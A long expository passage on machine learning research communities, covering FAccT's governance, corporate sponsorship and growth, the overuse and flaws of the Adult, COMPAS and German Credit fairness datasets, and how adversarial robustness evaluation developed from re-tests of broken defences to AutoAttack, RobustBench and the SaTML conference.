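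On a scale of 1 to 5, respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 for exposing members to ideas from other disciplines. They were less sure that a mixed pool of reviewers had improved peer review, giving that an average of 3.11. They thought developing algorithms had fairly high intellectual merit, but ranked it behind three of the other four topics for benefit to society and for future priority.

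The written comments were divided. Some respondents found technical definitions of fairness too narrow, and some warned that narrow definitions could excuse existing practices. One doubted having ever read a FAccT paper unrelated to machine learning. Others thought the critics had gone too far. One had heard people speak about engineers with "true disdain", and another complained that the scholarship had become all criticism. There was also a worry that FAccT might isolate researchers who care about values from the rest of computer science, in which case the criticism would mostly reach people who already agreed with it.

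### Who publishes and who organises

Mathematical papers on fairness come mostly from US institutions. In *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024) started from 681 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT and at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society that also began in 2018. They kept the 139 that gave a formal definition of fairness and studied a model that makes decisions. US institutions accounted for 78% of the author affiliations in these papers, and German institutions came second with 3.5%. The study recorded the countries of authors' institutions but not authors' race, gender or nationality, so it cannot show who within the United States gets to publish.

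This concentration probably affected how researchers framed fairness. The 80% rule is an American guideline, COMPAS is an American product, and the most common racial categories in the papers were "Black" and "White". A researcher in India who wanted to study caste would have found few definitions or datasets to build on. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, Septiandri and colleagues (2023) proposed that the conference seek submissions from more countries and require authors to report where their participants came from. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) argued that too many papers at the same two conferences reasoned abstractly from Western philosophy and too few examined concrete cases or the people affected.

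The committees have changed a good deal since 2018. Under the by-laws, steering committee members can serve two consecutive two-year terms, and executive committee members can serve one three-year term. A November 2025 copy of FAccT's steering committee page includes financial disclosures from 19 named members. Barocas, Friedler and the 2019 general chairs, boyd and Jamie Morgenstern, are not among them. Eight more disclosures are unnamed, so an early organiser could still be on the committee. Even so, the committee clearly differs from the organisers of the 2016 workshop, who were veterans of the first one.

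High turnover on the committee does not show that the founders lost standing, because term limits would have removed them however much people admired them. Citations are a better guide, and the early work was still prominently cited in 2021, when Hardt's 2016 paper headed one of the largest communities in the network.

### Company money

Companies have helped fund the conference from the beginning, with Google and Facebook among the funders in 2018. In 2021 the sponsors included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Twitter and OpenAI, alongside charities such as the MacArthur and Ford foundations. At least nine members of the steering committee listed technology firms as their affiliations. Young, Katell and Krafft collected this information in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022) and argued that companies use the conference to certify their commitment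 to ethics, while people harmed by their products have little part in it.

Their main example is a 2021 FAccT paper about Pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and colleagues audited the software and found that it met the 80% rule. Pymetrics had funded the audit and set the criteria. Four of the eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, and Wilson was on FAccT's executive committee when the conference accepted the paper. Pymetrics later advertised its product as independently audited.

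In their defence, the auditors disclosed the funding and the limits on their work, and stated that the company had not altered their methods or results. They also had access to source code that companies seldom show to outsiders. Young and colleagues replied that disclosure in the published version did little to help reviewers, who had seen an anonymous one. They also doubted that the group would have submitted a paper with unfavourable results, which is a guess, but a reasonable one given who wrote the paper. The choice of test is a more straightforward problem, because Selbst and colleagues had explained at the same conference two years earlier that the 80% threshold is only the first step in judging discrimination.

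Young and colleagues base their general claim of corporate capture largely on evidence from medicine. Reviews of many clinical trials have found that company funding is associated with results that favour the company, even when the methods are sound. Nobody had made a similar count for FAccT, and one paper with a conflict of interest cannot establish a pattern. Young and colleagues do show that the conference had no good way to detect such a pattern, because in 2021 it did not require full funding disclosures at the review stage.

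Young and colleagues also describe how hard it can be to separate company influence from criticism of companies. During the 2020 conference, Google's AI ethics team rented a flower shop near the venue for a day-long fair, where groups such as the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition had tables and workshops. Young and colleagues consider the fair the conference's most successful attempt to feature activists, and add that it made Google look radical to attendees.

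The rules on money have since become stricter. The conference introduced more detailed funding disclosures for papers in 2022, and in the same year it began requiring executive committee members to state their employers, funding and financial interests. In 2023 a working group reviewed the sponsorship policy, as FAccT's page of governing documents records. That October the steering committee voted for a set of changes, which FAccT (2023) added to its by-laws:

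- The sponsorship chairs should aim to get no more than 20% of sponsorship money from any one sponsor.
- The conference should publish what each sponsor gave and received.
- Nobody employed by a for-profit business can join the executive committee while another member works for one.
- Steering committee members must make the same disclosures as the executive committee.

These rules meet some of the critics' demands. They limit companies to roughly one of the seven to nine seats on the executive committee, but they set no limit for the steering committee. At least four steering committee members on the 2025 page worked for Microsoft, IBM, Sony or Google DeepMind. The rules also do not cover university research funding. One professor on that page lists grants from Amazon, Google, IBM, JP Morgan, Meta and Salesforce. Young and colleagues had asked for more, including a registry of research funding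 for all of computing and far more places for activists.

### The conference in 2025 and 2026

None of these disputes has slowed the conference's growth. According to the programme chairs' review for FAccT (2025), researchers submitted 725 papers in 2024 and 812 in 2025, and the conference accepted 218 of the 2025 submissions. The chairs for FAccT (2026) report 985 submissions and 325 accepted papers, which raised the acceptance rate from 27% to 33% in a year. They attribute the rise to the quality of the papers and a new stage in which authors could revise and resubmit. They accepted 109 papers outright and requested revisions to 304 more, of which they accepted 216.

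Authors in 2026 named one of six focus areas as primary. The accepted papers divide as follows.

| Primary focus area | Accepted papers in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and evaluation practices | 115 | 35% |
| Experiences and interactions | 78 | 24% |
| Power and practice | 40 | 12% |
| System development and deployment | 32 | 10% |
| Law and policy | 30 | 9% |
| Normative foundations and implications | 30 | 9% |

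The conference has no separate area for fairness. A new algorithm for fair classification would probably go under system development, and a comparison of fairness metrics under evaluations, which is by far the largest area. Evaluations was even larger among the 2025 submissions, when authors could choose several areas and more than half chose it. The chairs found that the evaluations label no longer helped them match papers with reviewers.

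The chairs in both years invoked the "big tent", a phrase from the 2019 strategic plan meaning that the conference should accept the widest range of computer systems, social problems and research methods. They made this their principal goal in the call for papers for 2025 (FAccT, 2024), and after the conference they conceded that there was room for improvement. However, the plan has always excluded work without social engagement and purely hypothetical problems, and it calls for problems that are realistic over the near term.

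The second limit discourages research on the dangers of future AI systems, and that research has developed mostly elsewhere. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 on AI safety. The researchers had to search the websites of laboratories and individuals for the safety papers, since much of that work appears as preprints and blog posts. People from the two fields do sometimes meet. In *What the FAccT?*, a newsletter about the 2024 conference in Rio de Janeiro, the writer recalls having "probably my longest conversation with someone from the AI safety community" and learning a lot from it.

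In 2025 some members tried to find out what the community wanted. The effort, described in *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), began with a CRAFT session in Athens, where six participants worked in pairs to complete phrases such as "FAccT is..." and "FAccT should not...". The organisers put the resulting 33 statements on Polis, a website where people vote to agree, disagree or pass. Voters can add their own statements but cannot reply to one another. By the beginning of August, 128 people had voted, and 59 usable statements remained.

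| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT is US-centric in content and attendees | 59% | not reported |
| FAccT is mostly focused on a single discipline, computer science | 25% | 47% |
| FAccT should not be sponsored by big corporations | 34% | 43% |
| FAccT should take only the minimum industry funding it needs to operate | 38% | 28% |
| FAccT should cut its reliance on sponsors by ending financial support for attendees | 3% | 72% |

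The last three rows help explain why the dispute over sponsorship remains unresolved. Many voters dislike company money, but hardly any would give up the travel support it helps fund. Asked whether FAccT acts on requests from previous years, 57% passed, presumably because they did not know.

The voters were about 6.5% of the members of the conference's main online discussion channel, and Dudy and colleagues could not tell whether they were typical. Statements submitted early also got more votes, because only nine people came back after their first visit. The vote led to a report to the conference's leaders, who are not obliged to act on it. None of the 59 statements addressed whether the conference should publish more or less mathematics. By 2025 members were arguing more about money, visas and the format of sessions than about how to define fairness.

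### Whether the mathematics lost its place or moved

Mathematical definitions of fairness have become a smaller part of a much larger programme at FAccT. Of the 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 that Chien and colleagues started with, 87 (about one in five) gave a formal definition of fairness and applied it to a decision-making model. The number of such papers rose over the period, as other kinds of work also grew. It is hard to determine whether the share has fallen since 2022 because the conference has changed its categories, and the 2026 focus areas do not match the topics that Laufer and colleagues used.

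Later papers built on the critique. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, argued that presenting fairness and accuracy as a trade-off is a case of the framing trap. One of the two best papers of 2018 had studied this trade-off. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the five traps from programs to the organisations that use them. They pointed out that managers, caseworkers and lawmakers also have to simplify, and analysed the requirements that a public employment service set for job recommendation software. FAccT therefore did not reach the closure that Selbst and colleagues feared, in which everyone agrees that a formula settles the matter.

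It is less clear what happened in the rest of the field. The mathematical work never depended on FAccT, since Hardt and colleagues had presented equalised odds in the main programme at NIPS (now NeurIPS) before FAccT existed. Researchers could still submit a theorem with no application to NeurIPS after the strategic plan of 2019. In 2026, FAccT received about 3% as many submissions as NeurIPS, so if only one in thirty NeurIPS submissions concerned fairness, NeurIPS would have received more fairness submissions than FAccT. None of the surveys of FAccT followed authors to other conferences or counted formal definitions at the general ones. A decline in this work at FAccT could therefore reflect a change in researchers' views or only in where they submitted their papers.

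The second explanation is at least plausible. In the urn model with reviewers, people with an outvoted framing do better if they start a separate venue. In fairness research, the critics instead changed the scope and reviewers of an existing venue. The mathematicians did not need to start another, because the general conferences had always accepted their papers. Because the two groups had separate reviewers, both framings could keep growing.

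The organisers were only partly responsible for the new agenda. Accountability became a more prominent topic during years of public anger at large technology companies, and researchers would probably have written more about regulation and corporate power in any case. But the organisers chose to publish this work at FAccT. They gave lawyers and social scientists their own tracks in 2020, and the growth of law, social science and ethics was most visible in the 2021 proceedings.

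## The datasets that fairness research kept using

To test a method for making decisions fairer, researchers need records of many people that include an outcome to predict and a trait such as race or sex. They have often reused the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 articles on fairness from seven conferences and more than twenty workshops between 2014 and June 2021. The articles used 226 datasets, but over a hundred appeared only once. Adult, also called Census Income, appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

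| | Adult | German Credit | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 respondents to a 1994 US census survey | Borrowers at a bank in southern Germany, 1973 to 1975 | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013 to 2014 |
| Outcome to predict | Income above $50,000 | Paying every instalment on time | Going to jail for a new offence within two years |
| Public since | 1996 | 1994 | 2016 |
| First fairness paper | 2009 | 2008 | 2016 |

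The Adult and German Credit datasets are older than fairness research. Both were available from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a free online collection that researchers used to compare learning algorithms. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced how fairness researchers came to use them. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini used German Credit in their 2008 paper. Calders and colleagues chose Adult a year later, partly because it listed sensitive traits, and a much-cited 2013 paper by Zemel and colleagues made it popular. ProPublica's journalists compiled the COMPAS data from public records for their 2016 article and then released it. The fairness workshops, which began in 2014, therefore did not introduce any of the three datasets, although they may have helped spread them.

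The same three datasets were also the most used at FAccT, the field's own conference. Laufer and colleagues found that, of the 75 FAccT papers that used an off-the-shelf dataset between 2018 and 2021, 18.7% used Adult, 17.3% used COMPAS and 10.7% used German Credit. Only 23 of the conference's 224 papers used original data, but that was more than the 14 that used Adult.

### Faults in the data

Predicting whether somebody earns more than $50,000 has no obvious use, and the threshold was high for 1994, when the median US income was $26,000. Ding and colleagues calculated that it was at the 76th percentile of all incomes, the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. A program that always answered "below" would be right for about 88% of Black people but only 76% of the whole population. A standard statistical classifier trained on Adult is 91.4% accurate for Black people and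 92.7% for women, compared with 85% overall. Models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups, but on Adult they seem to do better, mainly because so few members of these groups earned more than the threshold.

Adult records only whether each person earned more than $50,000. To find out how other thresholds would have changed results, Ding and colleagues matched the dataset column by column with the original census files, which also contained people's actual incomes. They found exact matches for 13 of its 15 variables. They then tested three methods of enforcing demographic parity (here, equal rates of high-income predictions) at thresholds from $6,000 to $70,000. Enforcing parity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, so a researcher who tested only on Adult would underestimate how much accuracy can be lost. One likely reason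 for the difference is that the groups' rates can't differ by much when few people in any group earn more than the threshold. With one of the methods, violations of equal opportunity also grew steadily as the threshold rose.

German Credit includes only people the bank had granted a loan, not those it turned down. A worse problem for fairness research is that one column combines sex with marital status, and one of its codes covers women who were married, separated or divorced as well as single men. The original documentation wrongly assigned each code to one sex, so researchers believed they could recover sex from the column. Ulrike Grömping published a correction in 2019, but Fabris and colleagues list several papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected trait. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024), Simson, Fabris and Kern found that 10 of 22 papers on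 German Credit reported extracting sex from the column.

The COMPAS data contain a processing error, which Barenstein (2019) described in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. ProPublica kept defendants who had not reoffended only if they had two full years of records, but kept those who had reoffended even if their records were shorter. The two-year files therefore overstate how often defendants reoffend. Suppose 1,000 defendants have two years of records and 400 of them reoffended, a rate of 40%. Another 500 have shorter records, and 150 of them have already reoffended. Adding those 150 and dropping the other 350 raises the rate to 550 out of 1,150, or 48%.

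A careful researcher can correct that error, but Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, were more concerned with faults that nobody can fix. The data record arrests, which may reflect biased policing, and there is no complete record of crimes to compare them with. A program's error rates can therefore be equal across groups when measured against arrests but unequal when measured against actual crimes.

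They also objected to how researchers used the data. One of them, while reviewing for leading machine learning conferences, had seen several papers that treated "high risk" as the desirable outcome because the dataset codes it as the positive label. Under this coding, equal opportunity gives reoffenders in each group the same chance of a high-risk label, but it does not equalize the chance that defendants who don't reoffend receive one by mistake. Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using COMPAS as a general test of fairness methods.

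This criticism came from inside the field. Hardt co-wrote the paper on Adult, and Venkatasubramanian, another veteran of the fairness workshops, co-wrote the one on COMPAS. Both papers appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

### Folktables and the counts since 2021

Ding and colleagues also offered a replacement called Folktables. This free software package builds datasets from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. Its five initial tasks are to predict a person's income, employment, public health insurance and commute length, and whether they moved home in the past year. Each task has a separate dataset for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task kept the $50,000 threshold so that it could replace Adult, although the package offers others. The threshold was less extreme by then, because about 37%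 of the people in the 2018 data earned more than $50,000.

Simson, Fabris and Kern counted how often researchers used each dataset before and after this release. The table shows each dataset's share of all the uses they recorded.

| Dataset | Up to 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30.0% (84 uses) | 20.3% (13 uses) |
| Folktables | not yet available | 15.6% (10 uses) |
| COMPAS | 24.6% (69 uses) | 12.5% (8 uses) |
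| German Credit | 9.3% (26 uses) | 6.2% (4 uses) |

Folktables became the second most popular dataset within two years, but researchers kept using Adult. Use of the older datasets may have fallen less than the table suggests, because the 2023 figures cover only FAccT and ICML and include work on images and text, while the earlier figures cover more venues and only tabular data. The 2023 sample is also small, with about 64 uses in all.

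Adult is still far ahead in a count that covers only federated learning, which trains a shared model without pooling everyone's data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) reviews 48 works. About two-thirds used Adult and a quarter used COMPAS, while 8% used the employment task from Folktables and 6% its income task. The review includes papers written before Folktables existed, so it is poor evidence about recent dataset choices.

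Three papers from 2026 differ in their use of Adult and COMPAS. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* evaluates mainly on 120 tasks from the survey behind Folktables and includes Adult and COMPAS among its additional datasets. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* replaces Adult with Folktables but keeps COMPAS. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* uses Adult, which it calls arguably the most studied benchmark.

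Researchers who study language have built separate tests. By 2021, according to Fabris and colleagues, these included WinoBias and Winogender, which test whether a program relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and BOLD, which measures bias in the text that language models write. Researchers have also used the older tabular datasets in work on language models. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of language models and software fairness, evaluates ways of reducing bias on Adult, COMPAS and a credit dataset, all of which it describes as well established.

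### Why researchers kept them

The old datasets come from real life, include protected traits, and have outcomes that differ between groups. As Fabris and colleagues point out, using them also signals that the researchers did not make up data to suit their method. But other datasets have these merits too, and Fabris and colleagues documented more than two hundred that fairness researchers had already used.

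Relying on three datasets is risky because a fairness method that performs best on Adult may do badly on other datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods on 136 combinations of a dataset and one or more protected traits, drawn from FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets. The ranking of the methods varied considerably, and none was consistently the best.

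Bao and colleagues mainly blamed peer review. Once an influential paper has used a dataset, later authors repeat the experiment, and anyone who leaves it out risks rejection for failing to compare with earlier work. Conferences make this worse by giving authors less than a week to answer reviewers. An author who needs another experiment in that time will use a free dataset that already has demographic labels. This account is plausible, but it rests on the group's experience of publishing and reviewing, not on a count of rejections.

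*Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) is close to a pure case of lock-in. It accepts the criticism of COMPAS but still reports results on the dataset, so that they can be compared with earlier researchers' results there for the method it improves on.

The comparisons are less useful than they look, however, because papers that name the same dataset often use different versions of it. Simson, Fabris and Kern found eight ways of handling race in the COMPAS data. Of the 59 papers that gave enough detail, only one kept all six racial categories, and 53 reduced them to two groups. Nine papers prepared a second dataset, about a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, in seven different ways. The researchers ranked 13 models under each version. The rankings by predictive performance had an average correlation of 0.75, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The rankings by equalised odds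 averaged only 0.04, so the fairest model in one paper could be among the least fair in another.

Researchers also keep using the old datasets because they take little work to obtain and prepare. AI Fairness 360, a popular software toolkit from IBM, comes with five datasets, including all three of the old ones. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) takes four of its datasets ready-made from the toolkit. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) defends its choice of Adult, COMPAS and others by stating that they need no further cleaning, although Fabris and colleagues had warned that COMPAS needs more cleaning than ProPublica did. The rapid adoption of Folktables, a package that made switching easy, also suggests that the effort of switching had been a barrier. The size of Folktables can still be a problem. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of the FairGround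 datasets, including the old three and small versions of the Folktables tasks, but leaves out the full versions because the calculations would have taken too long.

Privacy law explains some gaps in the data. The EU's data protection regulation restricts the use of information about religion and health, and US law limits what employers may ask about disability. None of the 36 datasets that Simson, Fabris and Kern examined recorded religion. Three had information on disability or health, but none of the papers used it as a protected trait. Privacy law cannot explain why researchers chose Adult over other public datasets, or why they often ignored information about wealth and class they already had. COMPAS has weak privacy protection, since anyone can easily identify the defendants.

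The fairness conference FAccT probably contributed little to the habit of reusing these datasets. The habit began before FAccT existed, and researchers in software engineering and federated learning adopted the same datasets. FAccT's reviewers may have reinforced the habit, but so may reviewers at other conferences.

A conference could tell reviewers not to reject a paper for omitting COMPAS, and to accept a well-designed simulation instead. It could also require authors to explain why they chose a dataset and to publish the code that prepares it. Simson, Fabris and Kern could find such code for only 39% of the experiments they examined. FAccT's new revision stage may also help if it gives authors time to obtain suitable data instead of using what is already available. But a conference cannot change privacy law or make court records cheap to collect, and Bao and colleagues note that researchers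 may need years to build the relationships that give them access to such data.

New reviewing rules would work better if several conferences adopted them together. Authors may send a paper that FAccT rejects to NeurIPS or ICML, so they will keep the Adult and COMPAS results for as long as reviewers there expect them.

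## Robustness research after its critics, 2018 to 2026

Gilmer and colleagues complained in 2018 that defence papers assumed attackers would obey rules that no real attacker would accept. Other researchers had meanwhile found that most of the published defences failed even against attacks that obeyed those rules.

### Two rounds of re-testing

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. These were all the accepted defences that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except two backed by mathematical proofs. They kept to the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

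Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. Most attacks find a harmful change by following the gradient of the network's error. A defence can make this gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding randomness, so that standard attacks fail. But the harmful changes still exist, and a modified attack will find them. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. Under the new attacks, accuracy was zero for four defences, 5% and 9% for two, and 55% on MNIST digits for the last. The training method of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not obfuscate gradients, still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 45.8% they had reported.

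Testing then improved, at least nominally. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that hardly any defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The 2017 figure comes from Carlini and Wagner's re-test of ten detection methods, presented at AISec, so one of the early warnings appeared at a dedicated workshop.

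Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless defeated all thirteen defences they examined, which had recently appeared at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported every defence they had initially selected. Most of the defences made the original model no more robust. The teams behind twelve of the defences confirmed the findings.

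None of this required new techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues called the fault "methodological rather than technical". Authors often tested their defence with an attack that had broken somebody else's, without adapting the attack. One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was designed to hide the gradient, and ICLR accepted it two years after the first re-test showed why that fails.

Researchers could follow even good advice mechanically. Athalye and colleagues had listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as an attack that ignores the gradient outperforming one that uses it, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues found that authors had started treating the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Carlini had already used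 the phrase "cargo cult evaluations" in a 2019 keynote, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, for papers that go through the motions of a security test.

### Guidelines and a leaderboard

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, was the first organised reform. Its nine authors worked at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, and included Goodfellow, Kurakin and Mądry, who had done much to establish the small-perturbation problem. The group published the guidelines online as a document that other researchers could edit.

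They told authors to state a threat model, because nobody can refute a robustness claim that does not specify the attacker. They also told authors to try as hard as possible to break their own defences. Critics have to respect the stated limits. If a defence is meant to resist changes up to a certain size, a larger change that gets past it may be worth reporting, but it doesn't refute the claim.

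Carlini and colleagues agreed with Gilmer's group that limiting the norm of an attacker's changes to an input models real threats poorly. They kept such limits because they are well defined, and because a network that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly also fail against realistic attackers. They therefore called work on the problem "a useful exercise". However, a defence that passes this test may still fail against realistic attackers.

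The guidelines depended on authors' diligence, whereas the next reform gave authors a fixed test to run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a program with no settings for the user to adjust. They ran it on more than 50 models from recent papers. All but one scored lower than originally reported, often by more than 10%.

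*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard with AutoAttack as its standard test. On the main CIFAR-10 list, the attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255. AutoAttack runs its four attacks one after another, each on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. The score is the share of all test pictures that the network still classifies correctly after all four. Suppose a network gets all of 100 pictures right, and each attack fools it on a different ten. Its average accuracy over the attacks is 90%, but its score is 60%. The NIPS competition of 2017 had ranked defences by average accuracy.

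A stronger attack can only lower this score, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model and ranks models by it. Croce and colleagues also excluded models that generally have no usable gradient, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. They acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the leaderboard, but considered a reliable score more important than an open competition.

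Some defences still get a better score from AutoAttack than they deserve, as these entries on RobustBench illustrate.

| Defence | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, largest version (2024) | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Stable Neural ODE (2021) | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 18.50% | 7.40% |

Tramèr and colleagues had predicted this. They argued that for any fixed attack, somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it, so no automatic test can replace an attack designed by hand. Readers can also overlook the second column. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much ordinary accuracy is lost in making models robust, Bunzel (2026) still calls MeanSparse the most robust model on the list and gives its score as 75.28%.

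### What the scores show

The same program tests every model, so the scores can be compared across years, unlike the figures in the original papers. These are the best CIFAR-10 entries by date of publication:

| Year | Highest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |

The score rose by about 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. In 2026 the list had no entry dated after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the 2024 model first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 object categories instead of ten, the best score on RobustBench is 42.66%.

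Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set that year's record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained their network on 300 million synthetic images and measured how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of the data. The trend levels off at about 90%. They estimated that reaching that level by scaling alone would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time, even with unlimited data.

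They then showed people the altered pictures that their network had misclassified. In this small study, people also scored only about 90%, because roughly one altered picture in ten, including one labelled "horse", no longer looked like what its label said. The assumption that a tiny change leaves the label correct therefore fails often enough at the standard limit that a network could get a perfect score only by giving some answers that people consider wrong.

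Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel found that the models on the main CIFAR-10 list were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or similar design. These mistakes help an attacker who submits only unaltered pictures, as in Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack. The record-holding network classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the attacker would need about 16 attempts on average to find an error, twice as many as against Mądry's network. The attacker would need about 200 against the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, which is right 99.5% of the time.

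RobustBench thus gave researchers a much better way to measure the same problem. Croce and colleagues accepted that resisting small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and cited Gilmer's group as critics. They chose the norms because these were "the most studied settings in the literature". This meets two of the conditions for lock-in, because insiders accepted the criticism and kept the old test partly because others used it. It is more doubtful that researchers had an equally usable alternative.

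### Why weak defences kept appearing

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, an essay that accompanied the second re-test, Carlini (2020) mainly blamed the difficulty of testing, a shortage of qualified reviewers and poor incentives. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS were each receiving 50 to 100 papers on defences. Suppose a conference receives 80 such papers and assigns three reviewers to each. If half the reviewers can recognise an inadequate test, about ten papers will have no such reviewer. If only a quarter can, about 34 will.

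Authors had little reason to be stricter than their reviewers, because someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Claims that a defence works against every kind of attacker are the least likely to be true, but Carlini added that reviewers favoured papers that made them and rejected good papers with narrower claims.

Carlini's 2019 keynote gives some reason to doubt that a dedicated venue would solve the reviewing problem by gathering the experts in one place. Its list of broken defences starts with one from the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2016 and includes work from another leading security conference in 2017, so security reviewers had made the same mistakes as machine learning reviewers. Authors also wanted the prestige of the general conferences. None of the 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 list has a security conference or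 a robustness workshop as its listed venue.

The keynote also compared robustness with image generation. Generated pictures had gone from crude to convincing in three years, whereas after six years researchers could still fool classifiers on simple digits. Carlini proposed judging work by how much people learn from it instead of by how much it improves robustness.

By 2022 Carlini was questioning the purpose of the research. Carlini's talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* distinguished three aims, which call for different experiments:

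- *General robustness.* A classifier should cope with unfamiliar or damaged pictures, even if nobody is attacking it.
- *Robustness to the worst case.* A classifier should withstand the most harmful change within some limit, whether or not anyone would make it.
- *Robustness to practical attacks.* A system in use should withstand the people who have a reason to attack it.

The small-perturbation problem suits the second aim, but many papers on it gave the third as their motivation, which is why Carlini asked who the adversary was supposed to be. In the talk, Carlini acknowledged real progress in evaluation and in certified robustness, which can be proved mathematically. But Carlini was most hopeful about practical attacks and called for more work on systems that people actually use.

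### The meetings and the move to language models

From 2018, adversarial robustness had several dedicated workshops. The deep learning and security workshop, held with the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, hosted Goodfellow's keynote on the limits of the norm ball in 2018 and Carlini's on slow progress in 2019. Other workshops ran alongside the general machine learning and computer vision conferences. The first re-test of ICLR's defences appeared at ICML, as did AutoAttack, and the second re-test appeared at NeurIPS. Leading researchers used the dedicated workshops to criticise the field, but most of the results that changed its practice were published elsewhere.

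The field had no dedicated conference until the *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (SaTML). Papernot (2022) circulated the call in May 2022, and the conference aimed to help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel chaired the first programme committee. They had co-written the paper on defensive distillation, a well-known defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. This evidently did not damage their standing, and Papernot later helped write the 2019 guidelines.

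SaTML's scope was wide from the start. Its call for papers also covered fairness and transparency, and invited position papers and reviews that challenge long-held beliefs about an established area (University of Washington electrical and computer engineering department, UW ECE, 2022). The first two papers listed in the proceedings of the Raleigh meeting are on fairness (dblp, *SaTML 2023*, 2023). The IEEE repeated the aim of a unified community for the 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, so the organisers apparently did not think they had achieved it. Konrad Rieck, who in 2011 had described the security world's scepticism about machine learning, chaired the 2026 programme with Rachel Cummings (BIFOLD, *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions*).

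The field's problem framing was nearly a decade old when SaTML first met, so the conference could not have set it. Its founders did not start the move to language models either, since they issued their call for papers six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The move is visible in the programmes of other meetings. Most papers accepted by the AISecure workshop at ICLR in 2021 were about classifiers and images. In 2023 the RTML workshop, also at ICLR, included a talk on the robustness of ChatGPT. A workshop at ICLR in 2025 had posters on keeping chatbots on topic and on their tendency to make things up.

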